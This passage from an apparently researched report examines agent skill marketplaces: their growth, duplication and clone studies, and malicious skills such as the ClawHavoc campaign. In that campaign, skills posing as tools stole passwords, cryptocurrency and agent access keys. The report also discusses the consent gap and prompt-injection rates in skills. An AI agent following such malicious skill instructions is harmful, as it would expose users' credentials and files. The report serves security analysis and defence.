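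OpenClaw's popularity followed nearly the same curve. It was gaining hundreds of stars a day in mid-January, then gained 10,543 on 25 January and 25,432 on the 26th. On 5 February it gained 1,718, and by then new listings had slowed as well. Ling and colleagues infer that a wave of public attention led people both to try OpenClaw and to publish skills.

That is plausible, and there was at least one direct link between the two. The instructions for one installer, *add skill*, list Clawdbot among the agents it can install skills to. But the match in timing rests on a single peak, and Vercel had only just introduced skills.sh to the public. Any new catalogue grows by a large multiple in its first weeks because it starts near zero.

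A skill appears on skills.sh once someone installs it with Vercel's tool, and nobody uploads anything to the site. Ling and colleagues nevertheless treat the date of first appearance as the date of upload. A skill written in November could therefore count as new on 25 January, and Murag's tens of thousands of existing skills would have been enough to supply most of the increase. A few large repositories could also have produced much of the peak, since some hold hundreds of skills.

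The timing of the two peaks is also evidence against the idea that OpenClaw caused the boom. New listings on skills.sh peaked a day before OpenClaw's new stars did, so OpenClaw's busiest day can't explain the busiest day for skills.sh. OpenClaw may still have had an influence, because its stars were already rising steeply on the 25th. But people who had just discovered OpenClaw could publish in its own registry, which was less than a tenth the size of skills.sh. The creation dates of the files on GitHub would show how many of the 38,106 added skills were actually written in those three weeks.

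Growth did continue after OpenClaw's peak. By late February Vercel was tracking 69,000 skills.

### How many listings share a name

Ling and colleagues also made the first large measurement of duplication. They lowercased every skill name, removed special characters and grouped the names that matched, so `Code-Review` and `code_review` would count as the same name. By this measure, 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other listing. 18.7% shared a name with exactly one other, and a few names appeared more than 100 times.

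The study's heading for this result, "Nearly half of listings are duplicates", overstates it. Even if every shared name meant a shared skill, one listing in each group would be the original. Keeping one listing per name would remove about a third of the catalogue, by a rough calculation from the group sizes.

Ling and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated method, using a model to turn each skill's name and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Near-identical skills should then have similar embeddings even if their names differ. But most descriptions were short, and many followed the same templates. A skill that "reviews code changes for security problems" and one that "reviews code changes for style problems" would have similar embeddings, though neither could replace the other. The researchers concluded that similar embeddings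 didn't reliably separate true duplicates from loosely related skills, so they based their main figures on names.

Matching names is easier to check but can overcount or undercount duplicates. If two companies each write a skill called `code-review` from scratch, with entirely different checks, the method counts them as duplicates. It also counts a copy of `invoice-check` renamed `supplier-bill-audit` as a distinct skill. Ling and colleagues mention only the second kind of error and conclude that the true amount of repetition is probably larger than 46.3%. It could also be smaller, since they don't estimate the first kind. They had the full text of each SKILL.md, which they used to measure its length, so a simple comparison of the files would at least have identified the exact copies.

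Some skills share a name because one is an adapted copy of another. In Anthropic's interview *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*, Qu describes how people adapt Anthropic's skill for designing web pages. They install a local copy, delete the styling advice that doesn't apply to them and add the conventions of the styling library they prefer. He designed skills.sh with this in mind and calls skills "mutable knowledge". If the edited copy is in a public project and someone else installs it from there, skills.sh can list it next to the original under the same name.

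### What people published and what they installed

Ling and colleagues used a language model to sort each skill by purpose into one of 20 categories, based on its name and description. The four software engineering categories contained 54.7% of all listings. Web search contained only 1.4% but had by far the highest mean number of installs, at 1,268 per skill.

The table shows some of the categories. The last column is the number of listings in each category multiplied by their mean installs, and is approximate.

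| Category | Listings | Share of listings | Mean installs | Share of all installs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure (servers, deployment, set-up) | 9,664 | 24.0% | 114 | 18% |
| Code generation | 5,743 | 14.3% | 235 | 22% |
| Debugging and analysis | 5,319 | 13.2% | 103 | 9% |
| Text generation | 2,212 | 5.5% | 178 | 6% |
| Audio and video | 1,466 | 3.6% | 266 | 6% |
| Web search | 567 | 1.4% | 1,268 | 12% |
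| Local file control | 255 | 0.6% | 42 | 0.2% |

Ling and colleagues attribute the gap to how much work each kind of skill takes. A programmer can write down a testing routine in a few minutes, and many do, so installs are spread across similar skills. A search skill needs a reliable connection to an outside service, and its author has to repair it whenever that service changes. Few people make search skills, and the few that exist attract a lot of users.

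The gap is real for web search, but there is less evidence that programmers published too many skills for programmers. Software engineering had 54.7% of the listings and, by the same multiplication, about half of all installs. Its low mean install counts partly reflect duplication, because ten copies of a skill each get, on average, a tenth of its users. The web-search figure may also depend on one or two very popular skills, since a mean doesn't show how evenly installs are spread.

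Install counts measure use only roughly. An installed skill may never run, and Ling and colleagues warn that coordinated promotion can inflate the counts, which also miss private use inside companies. The means add up to about 6.2 million installs, but Vercel reported only two million later that month, possibly because skills.sh breaks installs down by agent, so a person who adds one skill to three agents may be counted three times.

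The study also had a model rate what each skill could do if it were misused or went wrong. The model put 54% of skills in the safest class and 9% in the most serious, which includes skills that can run arbitrary commands or handle passwords. Because the ratings are based on the worst case, a legitimate skill for managing servers would belong in the most serious class.

### Why supply grew so quickly

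A typical agent skill is a short piece of writing. The median SKILL.md on skills.sh was 1,414 tokens, or roughly a thousand words. Writing one requires only a text editor, whereas an Alexa developer had to program and run a server for each skill, and an app developer has to get past Apple's reviewers.

People don't even need a text editor to make a skill. Anthropic's October launch included a skill, skill-creator, that has Claude ask the user about a task, then create the folder, write the SKILL.md and add the other files. In December Anthropic simplified this further: "just describe what you want, and Claude builds it". Willison used Claude to write a skill for making extensions to his own database software, then installed it in Codex, where OpenAI's model followed it and produced a working extension. Mintlify, a company that hosts software manuals, automatically generates a skill for every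 manual on its service.

This opened publishing to people who don't program. Qu's favourite example is a marketer who had never written code before trying Claude Code. He wrote down what he knew about search rankings and has several skills in the top 100 on skills.sh.

Publishing was free as well. ClawHub charged nothing, a plugin marketplace needed one catalogue file in a repository, and skills.sh listed skills without any action from their authors. Authors could also gain from publishing more skills. Odell (2026), an engineer at the design company Canva, argues in *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab* that a repository with 50 skills collects more GitHub stars than one with three, whether or not the 50 are any good. Marketplaces benefit from large numbers too, because a big catalogue makes the platform look worth joining. Odell found one collection that advertised more than 1,000 skills but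 contained about a tenth of that. In another, the author had accidentally published instructions telling Claude to generate eight categories of skills over twelve weeks.

### Do the new skills add anything?

Odell thinks most of them don't. He ran the same tasks with and without a popular collection of skills on good engineering practice, and the output was identical. He argues that a skill consisting only of instructions is redundant if a language model could have written it, because the model using it already has that information. By that standard, a skill that tells an agent to write tests before code only uses up tokens.

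One engineer's trial with one collection is weak evidence for a claim about most skills, and he chose the repositories he criticises. He also concedes that a reminder can help, since a model may have learned that tests should come first and still not write them first until a skill includes that instruction. His stronger evidence comes from benchmarks run by others. In a benchmark of 880 evaluations by Tessl, which makes tools for evaluating skills, the largest gain came from a skill for an obscure command-line program, which raised the agent's score from about 52% to 88%. According to Odell, such benchmarks have mostly found weak effects or none for general engineering advice.

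Models can also give outdated information. In Latent Space's *Vercel's Andrew Qu on why agents are a new kind of software*, Qu says that models still sometimes recommend a Vercel database product the company retired years ago, and that a skill can correct this. At Vercel's February event, the developer Ben Davis asked coding agents to use a fairly new programming feature, with and without guidance. Without guidance, the code was completely wrong, though Davis had to use a stripped-down model to stop it from working out the answer. A skill, a link to documentation and a plain code example each fixed the problem, so the information mattered more than the format. Qu hopes many of today's skills will become obsolete as models learn what is in them.

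Ling and colleagues are less critical of repetition. They write that several versions of one skill can be useful if some have stronger safety checks, work with more tools or explain the steps more clearly. If the versions differ only in wording, they lengthen the catalogue without adding anything new and spread users' installs and feedback across nearly identical listings. The study didn't measure which case was more common.

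Odell's argument and theirs can both be right, because an edited copy may be valuable only to the person who edited it. When someone rewrites a web-design skill to fit their project's conventions, their agent gets information no model could have had. Odell recommends writing this kind of skill, and says it will often be useless outside the team. Once it is public, skills.sh can list it beside the original under the same name, and a stranger has to read both files to decide which to install.

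## From January 2026: malicious listings and the registries' first rules

Some of the skills listed in those weeks were malware. On 27 January 2026, someone uploaded the first skill in a campaign now known as ClawHavoc to ClawHub, and by 5 February at least 1,184 malicious packages had appeared on the registry. ClawHub responded with new rules against abuse. Researchers' published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to more than a third.

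In December 2025, the security research team Cato CTRL showed that a skill advertised as an image converter could install ransomware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain what it calls the consent gap. A user approves a skill once, based on its description, and may get no further prompt before it reads files or downloads code.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

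Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked the findings himself. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), 341 of the skills were malicious, and 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign. Koi disclosed this on 1 February and gave ClawHub the full list.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers, finance tools and the like. Most led users to software that stole passwords, browser data, private files and cryptocurrency. A few gave the attacker remote control of the machine or copied the agent's access keys.

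The attackers also uploaded many copies of their own skills. Koi's list includes dozens whose names differ only by a few random characters, such as 28 supposed automatic updaters, and 29 that imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line program. A check for near-identical uploads from one account would probably have caught much of the campaign without analyzing the malware.

The figure of 1,184 comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of Antiy, a Chinese security company. It is more than three times Koi's count, partly because Koi counted what was on ClawHub at the time of its audit, whereas Antiy searched the upload history, including packages that ClawHub had already removed. If some of those packages were new versions of the same skill, that would also widen the gap.

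The attackers also kept uploading skills. Antiy attributes 354 malicious skills uploaded on 31 January alone to one account, hightower6eu. By 2 February, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, had analysed 314 skills from that account and found all of them malicious. By 5 February, Antiy's total for the account was 677. A second account had 390, and together the two accounts made up 90% of the malicious packages.

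Koi raised its count to 824 on 16 February. That is still lower than Antiy's, probably because Koi missed packages that ClawHub removed between scans. ClawHub grew from 3,498 skills on 5 February to more than 10,700 by 16 February, so the campaign evidently didn't deter many publishers.

### Removal and the copies left behind

ClawHub removed most of the malicious listings within days. A security advisory on GitHub announced the manual removal on 3 February, two days after Koi's disclosure and a week after the first upload.

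The attackers returned almost immediately. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026), from Snyk, another security company, describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads that a Snyk engineer identified on 2 February. ClawHub removed it the next day, but later that day the engineer's colleague found a renamed version. On 5 February Antiy CERT found 60 packages from a single account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. PyPI usually removed malicious packages faster, but it had far more experience of such attacks.

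It isn't clear whether anyone warned the people who had already installed these skills. Koi doesn't mention any notice from ClawHub. Koi offered a skill, Clawdex, that checks a user's installed skills against its list, but users had to hear about it first. Antiy advised users to review their recent downloads, delete anything malicious and change their passwords.

Removing the listings did not delete installed copies, and deleting a copy doesn't recover a stolen password. The problem recurred in August 2026, when attackers added malicious code to copies of popular skills on skills.sh. Users had to delete their installed copies themselves after the listings came down, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

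### New rules at ClawHub

At the time of the campaign, ClawHub required publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, which an attacker could satisfy by creating an account and waiting.

By 5 February Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, had added a way to report skills. Each logged-in user could have up to 20 open reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. The limit stopped one person from flooding the system with reports, but it made reporting a poor defence against bulk uploads. Hiding hightower6eu's 677 packages this way would have taken 2,031 reports from at least 102 users, unless staff cleared reports or banned the account in the meantime. Three people acting together could also hide a harmless skill.

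According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the February findings prompted ClawHub to scan published skills automatically with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan, and to block downloads of any skill flagged as malicious.

ClawHub also publishes audit results for individual skills. Its page *JFrog Skills PoC* covers a skill that installs a software package whenever the user writes a message in capitals. The audit combines static analysis, which inspects files without running them, with checks for signs of known malware and for risks in the skill's instructions to an agent. It found that the skill did what its description said but called this "risky and disproportionate", since the skill changes the user's files without asking, and advised people to test it only in an isolated environment.

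### Scans on skills.sh and what they missed

skills.sh has less control over publishers, since nobody uploads skills to the site. It relies on outside scanners. By March 2026 it used three, from Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to *MalSkills* (2026), a study that tested a new detection method. Another marketplace, Skills Directory, also claimed to run security checks.

The scanners on skills.sh can disagree about the same skill. On 29 April, Snyk rated a skill for a command-line program from the software company JFrog a medium risk because it downloads and runs an installer from the web (skills.sh, *JFrog CLI*, 2026). Gen reported on skills.sh that the installation method comes from the vendor's official domain. Both descriptions are accurate. Downloading code from the web is generally risky, but anyone who wants JFrog's program has to download it.

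Some malicious skills got past the checks. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory. In an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42 found five on ClawHub that the registry hadn't blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted their skills. These numbers show that the scans had gaps, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many malicious skills the scans stopped.

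### The survey of 31,132 skills

Researchers were already looking for unsafe skills before ClawHavoc. Yi Liu, working with two overlapping teams, led two large surveys of SkillsMP and skills.rest, indexes that do not require a security review.

For the first survey, in December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills. They removed exact copies, very short files, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. A program called SkillScan then searched the remaining skills' instructions and scripts for 14 patterns, from hidden instructions to excessive permissions.

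SkillScan found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the skills. The most common were sending data out (13.3%) and gaining more access than the task required (11.8%). Skills that included scripts were more likely to have a pattern than those with instructions alone (odds ratio 2.12).

The survey calls all of these patterns vulnerabilities, whether they indicate deliberate malware, careless code or only the potential for harm, because its method couldn't reliably distinguish between them. A skill could count as vulnerable because it didn't specify the exact version of a package it needed. Among skills for security testing, 67.4% had at least one pattern, though many of those presumably contained attack techniques for legitimate tests.

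SkillScan was fairly accurate by its own definition. The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. SkillScan was right about 86.7% of the skills it flagged, and it found 82.5% of those labelled vulnerable. Its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so if the 200 were representative, the true share would be about 27%. The 26.1% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many skills had a risky pattern, but not of how many were malicious.

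The researchers described the 5.2% of skills that had a high-severity pattern as "strongly suggesting malicious intent". Their next survey was a better test of that claim because they ran the suspicious skills.

### The behavioural check of 98,380 skills

In January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two indexes and narrowed them down in three steps:

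1. They searched the files for signs of known attacks, using fixed rules for the code and adding a language model for the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys as bait, and monitored what it did. 762 candidates did something suspicious.
3. Two of the researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

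Confirmed malicious skills made up 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 630. One actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of them.

The indexes removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The researchers count this as independent confirmation, but an operator might remove a reported skill without investigating it. Removing a skill from an index also doesn't delete the original files on GitHub.

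The true number of malicious skills was probably higher than 157. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so they could have missed malware that waited longer. But they would have had to miss about 97% of malicious skills for the true rate to reach 5.2%. The first survey's high-severity patterns were evidently much weaker evidence of intent than its wording implied.

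### Why published rates differ so much

Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) covers 3,984 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh and other marketplaces. Of these, 13.4% had a critical security issue, and Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads, equivalent to 1.9% of the skills. The headline of Snyk's announcement (2026), however, includes "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads". (Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user didn't intend.) The figure of 1,467 is about 19 times the number of payloads Snyk confirmed. It is also 36.8% of 3,984, so Snyk seems to have counted every skill with any flagged problem as a malicious payload in the headline.

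JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, distinguishes malicious skills from suspicious ones more clearly. The scanner marks a skill as malicious only if there is high-confidence proof, and as suspicious if its behaviour could be harmful or harmless depending on context the scanner doesn't have.

Some of that context may be in the repository around the skill. A skill that reads a company's cloud passwords and changes its servers looks alarming on its own, but this behaviour would be expected in the repository of a well-known server management tool. *Context Matters* (2026) uses the repository to recheck high-risk scanner alerts. It compares the skill's description with the repository's documentation and code, and also considers the project's age, activity, size and popularity. A high combined score is evidence that the flagged behaviour may be harmless.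 The researchers inspected a sample of repositories by hand to validate the method.

This can clear many false alarms, but an attacker who took over an established repository would inherit its good score, and a new developer's harmless skill would start with a poor one. A skill uploaded directly to ClawHub may have no repository to check.

The measured share of malicious skills depends as much on the marketplace and date as on the definition. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. Koi's first audit found 12%. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%. If its researchers collected their sample after ClawHub's clean-up, that alone could explain most of the difference.

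Rates are much lower in broader collections. *MalSkills* covers about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. The security company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and found about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

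| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snyk | 3,984, several marketplaces | Prompt injection, according to the headline | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues, first survey | 31,132, SkillsMP and skills.rest | At least one of 14 patterns | 26.1% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills, first few weeks | Malicious | About 17% |
| Snyk | 3,984, several marketplaces | Critical security issue | 13.4% |
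| Koi | 2,857, ClawHub | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, first survey | 31,132, SkillsMP and skills.rest | High-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Suspicious | 2.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984, several marketplaces | Confirmed malicious payload | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556, ClawHub | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Malicious | 0.3% |
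| *MalSkills* | About 150,000, seven registries | Malicious after manual review | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, second survey | 98,380, SkillsMP and skills.rest | Malicious after a test run and manual review | 0.16% |

The three broadest collections have similar rates of malicious skills, roughly one in 300 to 600. Koi's rate of one in eight can also be right, because it describes a small registry during an attack. Adding Koi's 341 malicious skills and 2,857 listings to the second survey's 157 and 98,380 would triple the survey's rate to about 0.5%.

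The rate of malicious listings also depends heavily on how often attackers repeat the same attack. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for malware detectors, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 of which used the same basic trick. The researchers concluded that the collection reflected a few large campaigns, and they generated more examples to cover other kinds of attack.

### JFrog's count of 969

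In May 2026 JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* reported 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh. JFrog scanned the two marketplaces in early 2026 and says it filtered out many false positives. It doesn't give the number of skills scanned alongside the count, so readers can't calculate a rate. Dividing the count by either marketplace's later size would be misleading, because both were growing quickly.

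The count probably overlaps with the others. ClawHavoc took place in the same period, and if JFrog's scan included its listings, a few publishers could account for much of the total. JFrog also sells a skill scanner, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the threat, but it filtered its results, which makes the count more credible than a raw number of alerts.

JFrog warns against judging danger by the number of packages, using examples from npm. In one 2025 campaign, eight malicious packages leaked 83,000 secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Another campaign published about 80,000 packages that did no direct harm to users.

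## March 2026: how much of the stock is copied or superseded

JFrog's warning about counting packages also applies to harmless skills, since many listings can hold the same skill. The February study of skills.sh found that 46.3% of listings shared a name with another listing, but it didn't compare their files. In March 2026, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore posted a study that did.

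*SkillClone* (Zhu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) estimates that there were 2.45 listings for every distinct skill. The ratio falls to about 1.35 without one group of 61,651 skills, which the study counts as a single skill. The study also reports that 67% of skills in families of same-named copies are superseded by a better version, but its measure of "better" mostly reflects size.

The researchers crawled SkillsMP when it listed 196,134 skills and retrieved 155,547 of them. Most of the rest were in deleted or private repositories. They analysed 20,000 skills in an earlier version of the study and 137,470 in the current one, presented at a software engineering conference in October 2026.

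### Four types of clone

A clone is a skill similar enough to another to count as a copy or an adapted copy. Zhu and colleagues point out that similarity doesn't prove copying, because two people can write much the same skill independently.

Software engineers have long sorted copied code into four types. The study adapts these to skills, which mix front matter, prose and code. The last column gives a real example of each type from the study.

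| Type | Definition | Real case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identical apart from layout | At least five authors published the same PDF skill, each copy 7,068 characters long |
| 2 | Cosmetic changes, such as new names or small edits to the front matter | Two skills for LabArchives, an electronic laboratory notebook, are 99.7% identical, but one adds a company as the author |
| 3 | Some parts added, removed or edited, with the core procedure kept | A 57,000-character PDF skill keeps every section of the 7,000-character one and adds 29 code blocks |
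| 4 | The same purpose, carried out in a substantially different way | Two skills for testing websites share a description, but one has 26 code blocks and the other has none |

The Type 4 pair shows why comparing code alone can miss a copy. The original skill, by the GitHub user zebbern, explains how to test whether a website lets one user open another user's records. A second user moved the code into 24 separate files and replaced much of the text with links to them. The new SKILL.md had no code left to compare, but it still named zebbern as the author and kept the original description word for word.

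### How the detector compares two skills

The detector splits each SKILL.md into front matter, prose and code. It converts each part into a list of numbers based on the words it contains, with more weight on words that are rare in other skills. Then it calculates eight values for each pair of skills:

- *M*, *N* and *C*, the similarity of the front matter, the prose and the code, each between 0 and 1
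- the products *MN*, *NC* and *MC*, which are high only when both parts match
- *T*, the similarity of the two whole files, each treated as a single text
- *D*, the similarity of their shape, including word count, number of code blocks and length of description

A logistic formula turns these values into a probability that the pair are clones:

```text
P(clone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b + w1·T + w2·M + w3·N + w4·C + w5·MN + w6·NC + w7·MC + w8·D
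```

The researchers fitted the constant *b* and the eight weights to pairs they had already labelled. A *z* of zero gives a probability of 0.5, the cut-off for calling a pair a clone.

The two website-testing skills have nearly the same front matter (*M* = 0.95), partly overlapping prose (*N* = 0.60) and no code to compare (*C* = 0). The product *MN* is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the other two products are zero. Whole-text similarity is 0.61 and similarity of shape is 0.38. With the fitted weights, the probability is 0.82 (*z* ≈ 1.5), so the detector classifies the pair as a clone.

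The study contrasts this with two skills for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Their whole-text similarity is nearly as high, at 0.55, because they share technical vocabulary. But their front matter scores only 0.45, their prose 0.55 and their code 0.40. The probability is 0.31, so the detector rejects the pair.

The formula handles missing code less well than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They say the model learns to treat missing code as a lack of evidence, not as evidence of a difference. But *C* is zero both when one skill has no code and when two skills have completely different code, and none of the eight values directly records which is the case. Only *D*, which takes the number of code blocks into account, provides indirect information about this.

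Once it has found a clone, the detector assigns a type with fixed rules, which it applies in this order:

1. If every part that can be compared scores at least 0.90, the pair is Type 1.
2. If the scores are within 0.20 of one another, it is Type 2.
3. If the prose scores at least 0.50 and the code is missing or scores less than 0.50, it is Type 4.
4. Any other clone is Type 3.

The website-testing pair fails the first rule because its prose scores 0.60, and the second because 0.95 and 0.60 are too far apart. It meets the third, so it is Type 4. The second rule is flawed because it requires the scores to be close together but doesn't require them to be high. The Kubernetes pair, with scores from 0.40 to 0.55, would count as a cosmetic copy if it passed the logistic formula. The detector is therefore less reliable at sorting clones into types than at deciding whether a pair is a clone.

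### The test on 300 pairs

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on 150 pairs of cloned skills and 150 pairs that weren't clones. Half of the cloned pairs came from forks, which GitHub records as copies of another repository. The researchers made the other half by altering skills, for example by renaming variables, cutting sections or having a language model rewrite the text. Of the pairs that weren't clones, 100 matched skills from the same category and 50 matched skills from different categories.

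The detector found 139 of the 150 clones and wrongly flagged seven of the other pairs. Its precision was therefore 0.952 (139 of the 146 pairs it flagged were clones) and its recall 0.927 (it found 139 of 150). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.952 × 0.927 / (0.952 + 0.927) = 0.939

Comparing only whole texts scored 0.881, and a common method for finding near-identical documents scored 0.792. The detector's advantage came almost entirely from Type 4 clones, of which it found 46 out of 57. Whole-text comparison found about 38, and the method for near-identical documents found about 11.

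The score is slightly inflated because the researchers fitted the formula to the same 300 pairs they tested it on. When they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average F1 was 0.920. The test was also easier because they chose the 100 same-category pairs partly for having a similarity between 0.15 and 0.45. This left out unrelated skills with a similarity of, say, 0.6, which the detector would be most likely to misclassify.

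A larger problem is that half the test pairs were clones, whereas hardly any pairs in a real marketplace are. The earlier version's 20,000 skills form about 200 million pairs. A quick comparison of the prose rules out more than 90% of them, leaving up to 20 million for the full formula. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would produce up to 200,000 false clone pairs, compared with the 257,797 clone pairs the study reported in total. A test with 150 unrelated pairs can't show whether the real error rate is 1% or 0.01%. The current version has about 9.4 billion pairs, so even a tiny error rate matters more.

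### Results for 137,470 skills

The main results changed considerably between the two versions:

| Measure | Earlier version | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills analysed | 20,000 | 137,470 |
| Exact duplicates | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Skills in at least one clone pair | 75.3% | 66.8% |
| Clone pairs with two different authors | 40.0% | 95.3% |
| Largest linked cluster | 9,016 skills | 61,651 skills |
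| Listings per distinct skill | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| Superseded skills in clone families | 41% | 67% |

In both versions, most skills had a clone but relatively few were exact duplicates, so people seem to edit what they copy. In the earlier sample, 96% of the pairs in groups of same-named clones were modified versions. This fits Qu's account of people adapting Anthropic's web-design skill to their own projects.

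The ratio of listings to distinct skills fell even though the sample grew. A larger random sample should have a higher ratio, because it is more likely to include both a skill and its copy. One likely reason for the fall is that the earlier sample wasn't representative, since ten of its 1,060 accounts had published 57.8% of its skills. The detector's settings may also have changed between versions.

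The jump in the share of pairs with different authors, from 40.0% to 95.3%, is less dramatic than it looks, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of copies. If 41 accounts each publish the same skill, the copies form 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 pairs, while ten skills each duplicated once by their own authors form ten pairs. The 95.3% therefore mostly reflects the most-copied skills and doesn't mean that 95.3% of copied skills came from somebody else.

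### The cluster of 61,651 skills

To count distinct skills, Zhu and colleagues link every pair of clones and treat each linked cluster as one skill. A skill with no clones counts as its own cluster. The 137,470 skills form 56,043 clusters, which gives the ratio of 2.45 skills per cluster.

This works well for a skill and its direct copies, but it also groups skills that don't resemble each other. Suppose `invoice-check` resembles a skill for checking purchase orders, which resembles one for checking spreadsheets, which resembles one for cleaning up survey data. Each link might be reasonable, but the method counts all four as one skill, even though nobody would use the survey skill to check an invoice.

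These chains get longer as a catalogue grows, because each new skill can connect clusters that were previously separate. One cluster in the current version contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the total. It is very unlikely that nearly half of everything the researchers analysed was one skill. Leaving the cluster out gives:

(137,470 − 61,651) / (56,043 − 1) = 75,819 / 56,042 ≈ 1.35

The ratio of 1.35 isn't a good estimate for the whole catalogue either, because it excludes the 61,651 skills most likely to include heavily copied ones. The overall ratio would be about 1.8 if each distinct skill in the cluster had three listings on average, and about 2.2 if each had ten. The researchers could measure the actual average by requiring every member of a cluster to resemble one central skill, which would break up the chains.

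A separate count supports the lower end of this range. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 90,052 SKILL.md files from GitHub for a library of skills. It counted two skills as near-duplicates if at least 80% of the five-word sequences found in either file appeared in both. By this measure, 26.9% of the skills had a near-duplicate. If these skills all came in pairs, there would be 1.16 listings per distinct skill, and the ratio would be at most 1.37 even if they all belonged to a few huge groups.

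That test misses reworded copies, so the true ratio could be higher. Sha and colleagues also searched for similar meanings with seven language-processing models, but the results were unusable. At the same cut-off, the share of near-duplicates ranged from 49% to 93% depending on the model. When the researchers read some of the matching pairs, they found clearly different skills on related topics. The Bosch and Carnegie Mellon researchers had the same difficulty on skills.sh in February. SkillClone's similarity measures are simpler, but they also rely on shared vocabulary, so some of the links in its giant cluster may reflect only shared topics.

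Duplication was much rarer on ClawHub, where 5.4% of 11,389 skills had a near-duplicate. In a hand-picked set of 932 skills from GitHub, duplication reached 65%, probably because people copy popular skills most. Identical copies of one skill for PowerPoint files appeared in 41 repositories.

### Why counts of identical files disagree

Two studies found very different shares of exact duplicates, although these should be the easiest kind to count. A program calculates a hash for each file, a short code that changes if even one character does, and looks for matches. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.52% of the files downloaded through SkillsMP in June 2026 had identical hashes, compared with 14.6% in the clone study.

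SkillsMP had grown roughly eightfold by the June crawl, but growth alone can't explain why the duplicate share was 14.6% in the clone study and 0.52% in the crawl. The first figure is about 20,000 files, and the second is about 7,500 of 1,434,046. Even if every skill added in between had been unique, the original 20,000 duplicates would have made up 1.4% of the June files. Either most of those duplicates had disappeared or the two teams counted differently.

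SkillsMP may have started to filter out identical files. Some accounts full of copies may also have been deleted or made private, and Jia and colleagues couldn't download about one listed skill in eight. Another possibility is that their program added a repository's address to each file before calculating the hash, which would have given identical skills different fingerprints. But they describe the fingerprints as hashes of the content, which makes this less likely.

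Sha and colleagues' count is closer to the clone study's. In their library, 9,831 skills had the same text as another, ignoring trivial differences, and almost all of these came from GitHub. That is roughly one in ten of the 102,373 skills they took from GitHub and ClawHub. The low figure from June therefore looks like the exception, and the simplest explanation would be a filter at SkillsMP.

### What "superseded" measures

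The clone study by Zhu and colleagues groups skills with the same name into families and compares the members of each family on length, number of code blocks and coverage of prose. A skill is superseded if its family includes a strictly better variant, presumably one that scores higher on all three measures. This applied to 2,360 of the 5,735 skills in families (41%) in the earlier version of the study, and to 67% in the current version.

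None of the three measures tests whether a skill works. In the PDF family of the earlier version, one skill of 56,613 characters superseded 25 of the 26 copies. That skill is about 14,000 tokens long, nearly three times the maximum that the format's developer guide recommends. For someone who only wants to extract text from a PDF, the 7,068-character version may well be better because it uses far fewer tokens.

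The measure also penalises some sensible edits. Later versions of `code-review` were 1.4 times as long as earlier ones but had 60% fewer code blocks, because their authors had replaced scripts with written guidance. Under this measure, such a version can't count as superseding the earlier one, even if it is better.

The method would count a high share of skills as superseded by chance, even if they were unrelated. Suppose six people independently publish a skill called `report`. If length, number of code blocks and prose coverage rise and fall together, the longest file beats the other five on all three measures, and 83% of the family counts as superseded.

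If the measures are independent, fewer files are beaten. The expected number of unbeaten files in a family of *n* is

(*A*² + *B*) / 2, where *A* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* and *B* = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*²

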